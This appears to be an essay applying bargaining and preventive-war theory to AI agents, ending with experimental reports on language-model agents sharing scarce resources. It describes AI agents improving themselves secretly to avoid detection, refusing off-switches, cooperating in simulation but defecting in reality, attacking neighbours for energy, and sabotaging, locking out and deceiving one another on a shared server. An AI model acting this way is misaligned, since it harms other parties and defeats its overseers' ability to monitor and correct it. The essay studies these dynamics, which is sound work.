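An agent that gains compute can use it to take more. Each time an agent gives up processors, it therefore weakens its position in the next negotiation.

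This doesn't make war inevitable. In a later model by Fearon, described by Powell, the two sides never fight if small transfers change the odds of victory only slightly. Instead, the weaker side gives up a little at a time. War requires a jump in the odds, and Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee fighting. If d is 20 percent, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points, which is more than a single river or mountain pass is likely to provide.

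Agents could transfer compute one processor at a time, so most disputes over it should end in gradual concessions. The exceptions would be resources that take an agent past a threshold, such as the last processors it needs to train a much better model, or the only plant that makes processors. Gradual concessions also do little for an agent with a bounded goal, because if it needs three sites to keep its archive safe, it can't keep giving up sites.

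### What self-improvement changes

Rapid self-improvement could affect the size, speed and visibility of power shifts. Even fairly modest improvements can produce a shift large enough to cross the threshold. For example, the declining agent might have 60 units of strength today and the rising agent 40, with each agent's chance of winning equal to its share of the total. The declining agent's chance falls from 0.6 to the 0.53 threshold when the rising agent grows to about 53 units, an increase of a third. A rising agent that could double its strength in one period would go far past the threshold.

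The speed of the shift may matter more. Suppose q falls by 5 points each period for eight periods, from 0.60 to 0.20. The declining agent never attacks, because its rival can give it enough of each period's output to make waiting worthwhile. If the same 40-point drop happens all at once, the declining agent attacks immediately. Negotiating faster wouldn't help, because an agent that could improve that much overnight could hand over only one night's output before the balance changed.

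An agent must also spend more resources to deter a fast-improving rival, and the prospect of continuing to do so can tempt the agent to attack. Powell cites a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who was considering how the United States could deter a Soviet Union with a growing nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship, and that it might then have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

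The visibility of an agent's improvement is the hardest factor to predict. A state can watch its rival build a railway or train an army, but an agent might improve by rewriting its software on hardware it already has, which its rivals may not be able to see.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), used the theories of Fearon and Powell to argue that a war between AI systems and humanity is fairly likely. He gives three reasons to expect large power shifts:

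- AI systems become more capable as developers use more data and compute to train them.
- Some abilities appear suddenly, as in a 2022 study in which models abruptly improved on various tests once they were large enough.
- AI systems that help to improve AI systems could make progress accelerate.

Fearon argues that sudden jumps are the most dangerous of these shifts, because gradual ones leave room for bargaining. Goldstein also cites research suggesting that leaders treat the speed of a shift as a sign of how far it will go, and that a fast shift leaves them less time to find allies or reach an agreement. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent such a sudden shift.

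He adds that some of the most obvious compromises would themselves shift power. If humans let AI systems improve themselves a little, the systems become a little stronger. If the systems accept an off-switch, they become much weaker.

This part of the argument carries over to AI agents. An agent could ask its rival to stop improving or to accept an off-switch, and the rival would have the same reason to refuse. But humans can expect to be the declining side against AI, whereas two agents may both be improving. Neither may know which will be ahead next month. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leading agent is the one with a reason to attack early. An agent that leads now and expects to lose its lead would have both that reason and the declining side's reason.

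Goldstein's other two causes of war depend more on the differences between AI and humans. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, partly because they analyze evidence differently and because many people will assume that AI systems can only be docile. Two agents built in similar ways might reason much more alike, though they too would have no past wars to learn from.

He also expects a war between humans and AI systems to escalate because the two sides lack obvious limits that both could respect. Humans have cities and civilians, but AI systems may have neither, so they may get nothing in return for sparing civilians. Two AI agents would be more alike, so each could spare the other's backups and expect the same treatment.

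Goldstein suggests preventing sudden shifts by capping growth in AI capabilities. Humans might enforce a cap on the systems they control, but a cap agreed between agents under anarchy would be another promise that the faster-improving agent might break.

### Could the rising agent buy peace?

When q is 0.3, peace is worth 1.9 to the declining agent and attacking is worth 4, so a payment of 2.1 in advance would make peace worth as much as attacking. The rising agent should be willing to pay this from other savings, because peace would still leave it with 6, compared with 2 from a war. Fearon mentions a similar practice that European states once used, called "compensation". A state that had gained territory was expected to allow others matching gains, which reduced their incentive for preventive war.

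The rising agent has to give its rival something it can't easily take back once it is stronger. Defenses would work better than money because they also raise q. If the rising agent helped its rival build enough offline backups to keep q at 0.54, it wouldn't have to give anything else.

Because the agents are software, the rising one could also give its rival a copy of the improvement, an option states rarely have. If both agents doubled their strength, q would stay at 0.60. But the rival would have to trust code that might contain a hidden flaw, and an improvement designed for one agent might not work in another.

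Joint growth can also give the agents more to lose from a war. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* observes that large power shifts don't always cause wars, and that states can compete and cooperate at the same time, which complicates the decision to attack. But joint growth prevents war only if the declining agent gets part of it, for example through better patches for software that both agents run. Suppose cooperation would double the power plant's output from tomorrow, and war would end the cooperation. If the rising agent still concedes no more than it must, it keeps the whole increase, and peace is worth the same 9q − 0.8 to the declining agent as before.

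The worked case also assumes that the rising agent will want the extra output. A bounded agent that already had enough, including enough to protect itself, might permanently leave its rival half of the output even when it could take more. If the declining agent also got all of today's output, peace would then be worth 5.5 to it. When q is 0.3, the declining agent should wait if it thinks there is at least a 58 percent chance that its rival is bounded in this way. The rival's goal therefore still matters, even though war in Fearon's model doesn't depend on uncertainty about motives.

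### Shifts that nobody can see

The declining agent in the worked case knows exactly what will happen tomorrow. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) drops this assumption and treats a power shift as something a state chooses to bring about, usually by investing in its military. If others can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the state knows that a large investment would provoke a preventive war and doesn't make one. If others can't see it, the state may be tempted to complete the shift before they can respond, and they may strike without conclusive evidence.

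Self-improvement is also a choice, and in the power plant case the rising agent may have a reason to do it secretly. If it doesn't improve, it has to leave its rival output worth 4 and can keep 6. If it improves openly and q is about to fall to 0.3, its rival attacks, and the rising agent can expect 2 from the war. If it improves undetected, it ends up with 8.7. So secret improvement is worth trying if the chance of getting caught is below about 40 percent.

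The declining agent can work this out too. Suppose it thinks q will either stay at 0.60 or fall to 0.3. It should attack if it puts the chance of the fall above about 22 percent, even if its rival hands over all of today's output. This reasoning could lead it to attack a rival that had never tried to improve itself.

Monitoring might therefore be more useful for predicting an agent's strength than for judging its intentions. Evidence that a rival is training a model suggests that the rival may soon be stronger. If agents could detect such training reliably and early, the threat of an attack might deter rivals from trying it. But the threat would also deter peaceful agents from improving, including those that only wanted better defenses.

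Uncertainty about future shifts in power sometimes makes war less likely. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in models where states know what is coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of a preventive war between states, but that an evident intelligence explosion in a rival's systems would raise it. Self-improving AI agents would be less likely to dismiss the possibility. Past capabilities might also be a poor guide to future ones if the agents improved in jumps.

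### Survivors and bystanders

A preventive attack solves the declining agent's problem only if its rival doesn't recover. States rarely disappear after losing a war, and an AI agent might survive as a single hidden copy that could rebuild quickly, especially if it kept its improved software.

Suppose a hidden copy of the rival retakes the plant one period after half of the declining agent's victories. Attacking today is then worth only 1.3, and if later wars carry the same risk, the threshold falls from 0.53 to about 0.42. If a copy retakes the plant after three quarters of victories, the value of attacking is slightly negative, and the declining agent waits no matter how far q will fall.

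Retaliation that only increases the declining agent's losses from war has a weaker effect. If those losses rise from 2 to 4, both now and later, the threshold only falls to about 0.51. Larger losses make attacking today less attractive, but they also weaken the declining agent's later threats to fight, so its rival can offer it less. The losses have to reach 5 to rule out an attack by the declining agent.

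The reactions of third agents could matter more, because they might punish an unprovoked attack now but accept resistance to an unreasonable demand later. If an unprovoked attack lowers the declining agent's payoff by another 2, perhaps because others stop selling it electricity, the threshold falls to about 0.31. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried to avoid making Germany look like the aggressor, partly to keep British opinion from turning against it. Fearon notes that, until the end of the crisis, such political drawbacks competed with the military advantages of striking first.

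Third agents can punish an attacker in this way only if they know who it is. Hammond and colleagues warn that attacks between AI systems could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect if offensive cyber capabilities improve faster than defensive ones. An agent that could disguise its attack as a hardware failure would have little reason to worry about its reputation. Third agents might also fear the rising agent and decide not to punish whoever stopped it.

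## Would fully rational agents avoid the spiral?

A war between AI agents would destroy hardware, power supplies and data that both sides could have used. Some people who write about advanced AI conclude that sufficiently rational agents would never fight one. In their view, war happens only because the two sides disagree about who would win, so at least one side is wrong and is harmed by its mistake. They expect AI agents that reason well to agree on the likely outcome, divide the resources accordingly and keep what the war would have destroyed. Fearon asked why states don't do this.

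Some writers have suggested that agents could avoid a full war by committing in advance to accept the result of a simulated one, or to let a war over 1 percent of the resources decide how the rest is divided. The agents could also merge by building a single successor that pursues both goals, with more weight on the goal of whichever agent would have done better in a war. If one agent had a device that could destroy half of what the other valued, the successor would give that agent's goal extra weight, so nobody would need to use the device.

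A bargain of this kind could prevent a war without preventing the stockpiling. Suppose two agents divide $100 in proportion to their arms, because arms determine who would win. If one has spent $25 on arms, the other also does best by spending $25. They then split the money evenly and peacefully, but have wasted $50 between them. They could save that money too by negotiating before they arm, but they would have to meet early enough, and each would have to trust the other not to arm afterwards.

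### Could they disagree about who would win?

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior probabilities must give an event the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose each of two agents has a 50 percent chance of having found a secret flaw in the other's software. If only one has found a flaw, it would win a war 90 percent of the time. If both or neither have, the odds are even. An agent that has found a flaw therefore puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent. If both have found flaws, and a war would use up 10 percent of the resources at stake for each of them, each insists on at least 60 percent, and no division satisfies both. If they honestly announce their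 estimates, each hears "70 percent", infers that the other has found a flaw too, and lowers its own estimate to 50 percent. Both then prefer an even split to war.

This argument depends largely on the agents being honest. An agent that has found nothing should put its chance of winning at 30 percent, but it could claim 70. If its rival has also found nothing, admits this and believes the claim, they will divide the resources as if the liar had a 90 percent chance, when the real odds are even. A rational agent therefore has reason to lie and to disbelieve what it hears. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because neither agent knows the other's real estimate.

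The agents may also lack a shared prior, especially if different developers built them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, as Goldstein notes, so two agents might start with very different estimates of who would win. Optimists reply that agents with different priors can treat each other as having different values, and strike a bargain that gives each of them more in the cases it thinks more likely. This is possible because an agent that thinks a coin is 90 percent likely to land heads accepts the same bets as one that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. The agents then don't need to agree on the probabilities, but each still has to find out what the other really believes and trust it to keep the bargain.

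### Fear without mistakes

Much of Jervis's work on spirals concerned errors of perception, such as failures of empathy, that perfect reasoners wouldn't make. But Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, described the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which suggests that spirals could happen without such errors.

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models an arms race in which each state is either greedy or a security seeker and knows only its own type. Each gathers private, fallible intelligence about the other, so some security seekers start out trusting and others fearful. Because neither state knows what the other's intelligence reported, each is unsure what the other thinks of it, as well as what the other wants. The states then choose whether to build arms, see each other's choices and correctly update their beliefs.

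Suspicion can grow between two security seekers even when both reason correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of agents are greedy, intelligence reports are right 80 percent of the time, and every agent builds except security seekers that receive reassuring reports. A security seeker that receives an alarming report should put the chance that the other agent is greedy at 50 percent. If it then sees the other build, it should raise this to 83 percent, because a greedy agent would certainly have built and a security seeker would have built only after a false alarm. Two security seekers that both receive false alarms will therefore both build, and each will wrongly become 83 percent sure that the other is greedy.

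Building raises suspicion in this example only because some security seekers would have held back. If all of them built regardless of what their intelligence reported, an agent that saw another build would learn nothing, and its suspicion would stay at 50 percent. In 64 percent of pairs of security seekers, both receive accurate reports and hold back, which proves to each that the other is peaceful. In another 32 percent, one builds and the other doesn't. The fearful agent learns that the other is peaceful, while the trusting agent's suspicion rises from 6 to 24 percent. Both build out of fear in only 4 percent of pairs.

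Kydd also found that even a fearful security seeker may hold back to show that it is harmless. This is especially likely for weak states and for those that would suffer greatly from an arms race and a war. By that reasoning, a bounded AI agent whose spare chips cost it little would be less likely to hold back. His model also depends on an advantage to striking first. Without that advantage, security seekers would be in no danger of going to war with each other.

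Rational spirals are uncommon in the example, where 8 percent of the pairs that both build are pairs of security seekers. If intelligence were right 95 percent of the time, the figure would be about half a percent. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) report that Kydd also concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. They argue that this needn't be true when the two sides meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions.

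In their repeated game, two players take turns moving first, and the one that moves second may mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one. Suppose mutual peace is worth 1 to each player and mutual hostility 0, exploiting a peaceful player is worth 0.5, and being exploited is worth −1. If the players moved at the same time, a peaceful player would cooperate only if it thought the chance that the other was hostile by nature was at most 33 percent. Moving first raises this limit to 47 percent if 5 percent of peaceful moves look hostile, because another peaceful player will probably answer a peaceful opening with peace. If 30 percent look hostile, the limit falls to 29 percent.

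Now suppose two peaceful agents, A and B, each start with a 20 percent suspicion of the other, and 5 percent of peaceful moves look hostile. A makes a peaceful move and B misreads it. B's suspicion jumps to 83 percent, so when its turn comes to move first, it makes a hostile move. A considers the possibility that B misread its earlier move but finds it unlikely. A's own suspicion rises to 72 percent, well above the limit, so its next opening move is hostile too. From then on, each meets the hostility it expects, and neither trusts the other enough to try a peaceful move.

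Fewer errors don't necessarily prevent this, because each error is more convincing when errors are rare. If only 1 percent of peaceful moves looked hostile, a single misreading would raise B's suspicion to 96 percent. It would help if A knew what B saw. A could then excuse B's hostile move and try again, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two peaceful players in this position eventually learn to cooperate. AI agents might be able to show each other what they saw by sharing their monitoring logs, if they could trust each other's logs.

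A poor memory can also help. In another version of the model, each player remembers only the other's most recent opening move. Once enough time has passed, both players can reason that they would probably have fallen into conflict by accident even if both were peaceful. Being in conflict is then weak evidence about the other player, so they try peace again, and they cycle between peace and conflict instead of fighting forever. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume throughout that players care only about the current round. A patient agent would have more reason to risk a peaceful move to find out how the other responds, so AI agents with long-lasting goals might escape traps that these players can't.

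### What perfect reasoning doesn't supply

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) took on the optimistic argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. They assumed that the agents maximize expected utility, so each chooses whatever gives it the best results on average, given its beliefs. They defined costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone than another possible outcome. Building on Fearon's work, they argued that, apart from a few implausible cases, such conflict can have only three causes: private information that an agent can't or won't disclose, inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination.

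Private information can lead to war even if every agent reasons perfectly from what it knows. Suppose agent A offers agent B a share of 100 units, and B can either accept or fight a war for all 100, which uses up 10 units of each agent's resources. A weak B would win 30 percent of the time, so it will accept an offer of 20. A strong B would win 70 percent of the time, so it will accept nothing below 60. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B is strong. If A offers 60, it is certain to keep 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if B is weak and can expect 20 from a war if B is strong, an average of 62. So A offers 20 and accepts a 30 percent chance of war. Ideally rational agents wouldn't be overconfident, but A still wouldn't know whether B is strong.

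B could try to prove its strength. Sometimes the option to offer proof is enough to reveal how strong every agent is, because strong agents offer it and everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. But proof can also reveal where an agent is vulnerable. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors measuring the army's strength would also find the weak point. Suppose in this example that A would gain 5 units by striking the right place and lose 10 by striking the wrong one. A wouldn't strike on a guess, but it would strike after an inspection, and B would lose 15. A strong B would then get 60 from the bargain but keep only 45. B expects 60 from war, so it refuses the inspection and they fight.

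In Fearon's and Powell's models, preventive wars happen because agents can't commit to keeping their promises. Better foresight wouldn't prevent these wars, since the declining agent attacks because it foresees a broken promise. Optimists sometimes answer that a sufficiently rational agent could commit itself. This makes their claim that rational agents would avoid the spiral close to true by definition, but an agent's ability to bind its future behavior, and to let others check that it has, depends on how it is built as well as on how well it reasons. Clifton and colleagues suggest that two agents could commit by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

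In miscoordination, the agents could reach a peaceful outcome, but each misjudges what the other will do. This can happen even if neither keeps a secret or breaks a promise.

A rational agent can also want almost anything, and Clifton and colleagues point out that some preferences make all three causes more dangerous. Suppose two agents have even odds in a war over the 100 units, and fighting would use up 10 units from each. If they care only about their own resources, both prefer peace at any split that gives each of them between 40 and 60. If each also counts every unit the other holds as half a unit of harm to itself, both prefer peace only between about 47 and 53. Developers could produce such spite by accident if they select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, since an agent can then do well by harming the others.

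### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents might be able to disclose information and make commitments in ways that states can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

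Those programs are fragile, since even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld later designed a sturdier program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. The opponent may be simulating it in turn. If each simulation has a 5 percent chance of cooperating outright, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 levels on average. Two copies of the program both cooperate, because each level copies the cooperation from the level below.

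DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this work to private information. In their framework, each agent commits to a rule that decides what it will do and disclose, depending on the other agents' rules. If all the rules match, the agents share all relevant information and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent has a different rule, the others punish it and tell it nothing. They proved that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives every agent at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. These outcomes include every efficient one, where no agent could do better without another doing worse.

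This solves the problem of B's weak point. B can limit the disclosure of its strength, which also reveals the weak point, to an agent that is committed to leaving that point alone and offering 65 units. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A keeps 35 instead of the 20 it would expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that approximates these rules without requiring an exact match. A cheater can exploit it slightly, because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally to stop the chain of simulations. If it has a 1 percent chance of doing this at each level, the cheater can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's largest payoff.

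An agent may not want its rival to read all of its code, which could contain secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other fully but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only the decisions and the information that their agents' rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents wouldn't need a mediator to negotiate for them, though each would need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the box.

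The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, not that the agents will reach it. There are usually many such equilibria, and each agent prefers the ones that give it more.

### Is the copy genuine?

An agent could share a doctored copy of its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it is hard to prove that the code an agent shares is the code that controls its behavior. Even if an agent let its rival read the code directly from the machine it is using to negotiate, it might have other copies elsewhere with different instructions. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a program that can tell when another program is simulating it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed their program to receive no information about which level of simulation it is on.

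A successor that two agents build together may be easier to verify than an agent that already exists, because both can watch every step of its construction. But they also have to hand over their resources to it. An agent that secretly kept a tenth of its compute could wait until its rival had given up everything and then attack.

Even a genuine copy may be hard to interpret. The commitments of an agent built from neural networks may be spread across billions of parameters, with no line of code that states them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained by different developers will understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. Clifton and colleagues worry that the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight might be to run computationally intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. The results might be impossible to summarize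 in a form that others could check.

These problems could be worst early on. An opaque agent might be able to redesign itself to be transparent, but its rival could grow stronger in the meantime. Suppose two agents are equally strong, and one spends three months on the redesign without growing while the other grows by 10 percent a month. If each agent's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the redesigned agent's chance falls from 50 percent to about 43. AI agents might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. Clifton and colleagues think such agents may be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment.

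Partial progress could even make matters worse, because an agent that can make its threats more believable may make more of them and carry some out.

### Commitments that clash

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) leaves out these difficulties by assuming that commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. The agents can still end up fighting, because each may make a commitment before it knows what the other has done.

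The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization in London, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Suppose the resource is 100 units and an agent that demands 40 always gets them. An agent that demands 60 gets 60 if the other demands 40, but only 20 if the other also demands 60, because they then fight. An agent does better to demand 60 if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to demand 40. If both think so, both demand 60 and they fight, although each has chosen rationally given its beliefs.

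If an agent demands 60 but will back down when the other agent makes the same demand, a rival that learns of this condition has every reason to demand 60. Each agent may therefore conclude that an unconditional demand is better, even though a conditional one might seem safer. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could instead agree in advance to settle clashes through a further round of bargaining, with another round available if that one fails.

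In the 2026 model, the most important choices come before the bargaining starts. Each agent decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and how much to learn about the other's commitments first. It can commit to only some things at first, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest to a successor. It could also commit to a program whose demands depend on the other agent's program.

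An agent may sometimes gain by refusing to learn what another agent has committed to. Suppose Alice is developing a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet commit to it. Bob might lock in a high demand now, expecting her to give way when she sees it. Alice can remove his reason to commit early by closing the channel through which she would learn of his demand. But Bob can close his channel too, and they might then commit to incompatible demands without seeing each other's. Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the agents know each other's estimates. The model doesn't assume an equilibrium, because each agent may be wrong about what the other has committed to.

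The Center on Long-Term Risk's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents could keep their original demands but add a clause to their programs. If the demands clash and both programs contain the clause, the agents accept a less destructive outcome than war. They don't have to agree on what a fair division is.

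However, the clause might also lead each agent to demand more, because a clash would hurt less. Suppose it raises the payoff from a clash from 20 to 30. Demanding 60 is then the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is more than 33 percent likely to demand 40. Without the clause, that probability would have to be above 50 percent. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept such a clause only if it doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands, and how to guarantee this is an open question.

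A related proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it protects as if it were valuable. The guardian of an archive could treat a threat to erase a worthless dummy archive as seriously as a threat to erase the real one. A rival could then extract the same concessions by threatening the dummy, and if it carried out the threat, nothing of value would be lost. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt measures like these by default, but worries that some will rule them out too early. A developer might forbid an agent to change its values without human approval and forget to make an exception for adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. A surrogate goal also arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments, so it might be too late for an agent that had already locked in its demand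 for 60 percent.

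## What do language-model agents do when they share scarce resources?

Unlike the agents in the bargaining models, language-model agents don't reason perfectly, so researchers have to find out by experiment what these agents do when a resource is scarce.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of language-model agents sharing a scarce resource. Five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. In two other settings with the same arithmetic, shepherds graze sheep on a shared pasture and factory owners pollute a shared river.

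The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month.

Each model played 15 times, five times in each setting, and a run lasted at most 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 months |
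| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 months |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 months |

None of the eight other models in the main results ever lasted the year, and their averages were all below two months.

Much of this failure seems to have come from poor foresight rather than greed or fear. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model separately how much to take, it chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Discussion helped the agents restrain themselves, and without the monthly conversations the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22 percent more. The agents also did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, which the researchers call universalization. Average survival rose by four months when each agent's memory included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone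 took more than a stated amount. But that amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents may have benefited as much from being given the number as from the moral reasoning.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 percent, and the catches became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it. The others could respond only by talking or fishing, since GovSim gives agents no way to attack or exclude anyone.

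These models are long out of date, so their survival rates are weak evidence of how current models would do. Researchers have since studied sanctions, elected leaders and reputation among language-model agents, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses the GovSim commons again to study self-governance.

### Why an empty lake is not a security dilemma

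GovSim reproduces the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the loss. An agent that puts ten extra tons of fish in its freezer leaves less for the others, but it can't use those fish to take what they have already caught. In a security dilemma, by contrast, the resources an agent has stored endanger its neighbors.

If the lake never ran out of fish, the commons problem would disappear, but unlimited compute would not end a security dilemma, because a neighbor with more of it could still break into an archive. If attacks were impossible, the archive's guardian could ignore its neighbor's compute, but the fishers would still empty the lake.

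Fear can contribute to both overuse of a shared resource and a security dilemma. A fisher may take too much because it expects the others to take everything next month. The same resource can also pose both problems, since electricity that an agent stores is unavailable to its neighbors and could power an attack on them. Hoarding alone therefore does not show that agents are in a security dilemma.

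### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

In a public-goods game, agents decide how much to put into a common pool instead of how much to take out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of such a game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group. If all seven agents are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. An agent trying to maximize its own tokens in that round should therefore contribute nothing, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a Stag Hunt.

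Among the four conventional models, Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, the other three averaged between 13.7 and 14.9, and no agent ever gave 5 or fewer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer 69 percent of the time, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 and gave 5 or fewer 51 percent of the time.

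Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning can lead models to free-ride, but their results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, don't fit this neatly. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, although free-riding also jumped to 30 percent at high effort. The researchers ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each, and each of the others five times. All the reasoning models came from one developer, so its training methods may explain part of the difference.

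The agents could harm each other, but only in a limited way. Before contributing, each chose between two groups. Members of one group got 20 extra tokens per round to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Although attackers spent less than their targets lost, every model used rewards more than punishments. By contrast, people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more than they rewarded.

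Agents couldn't save tokens from earlier rounds to punish others more severely, and they could avoid punishment entirely by joining the other group. A rich agent was therefore no more dangerous than a poor one, so the game had no security dilemma, even though its players could hurt each other.

### Agents that can kill for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let agents do much more harm. Their agents live on a grid, use energy at every step, and die if they run out. They can gather or share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take what it has. The prompt describes these rules without telling agents to survive.

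The researchers tested eight models under extreme scarcity. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so killing its neighbor could roughly double the time it has left. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 percent. One attacker told its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

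Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 percent to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a real survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model treated the situation as a game. The evidence is thin. They don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked five times out of six with one prompt and once out of six with the other. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

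Hunger alone could explain the attacks, but fear may have contributed, because an agent that expected an attack could protect itself only by striking first. The experiment can't separate the two motives, since every agent in the scarcity test was both starving and vulnerable to attack.

A stockpile also works differently here than in the security dilemma. The rules don't make an agent with 300 units harder to kill, or better at killing, than one with 20. Its reserve protects it from starvation but makes it a more rewarding target, so hoarding endangers the hoarder instead of its neighbors. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini, a substantial minority of agents saved far more than the 150 units they needed to reproduce. But the researchers had switched off attacks, so these agents weren't protecting themselves from each other.

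### Three agents and one server

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described a conflict over something that agents can't share. Anthropic assigned three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long.

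With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the server and disguised what they were doing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting out the rest or never ended. With the newer Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce.

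This is much closer to the security dilemma than an overfished lake is. The agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, which is the failure of imagination that Butterfield described. Defense and attack also looked alike, because a script that keeps stopping a rival's program protects one agent's work by destroying another's. Anthropic observed that agents escaped the conflict when they recognized that the others were also following instructions, which fits Butterfield's account better than Herz's.

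However, the agents' goals were incompatible because the server could run only one version, so they couldn't all be satisfied, as security seekers could be. They also weren't under anarchy, because they could ask a human to decide, and many did. And they competed to control the server rather than to build up resources, and the fastest agent could seize control at once.

The 98 percent is also less reassuring than it looks, because in some of the Mythos 5 episodes one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. An agent that had erased an archive instead couldn't have undone the damage.

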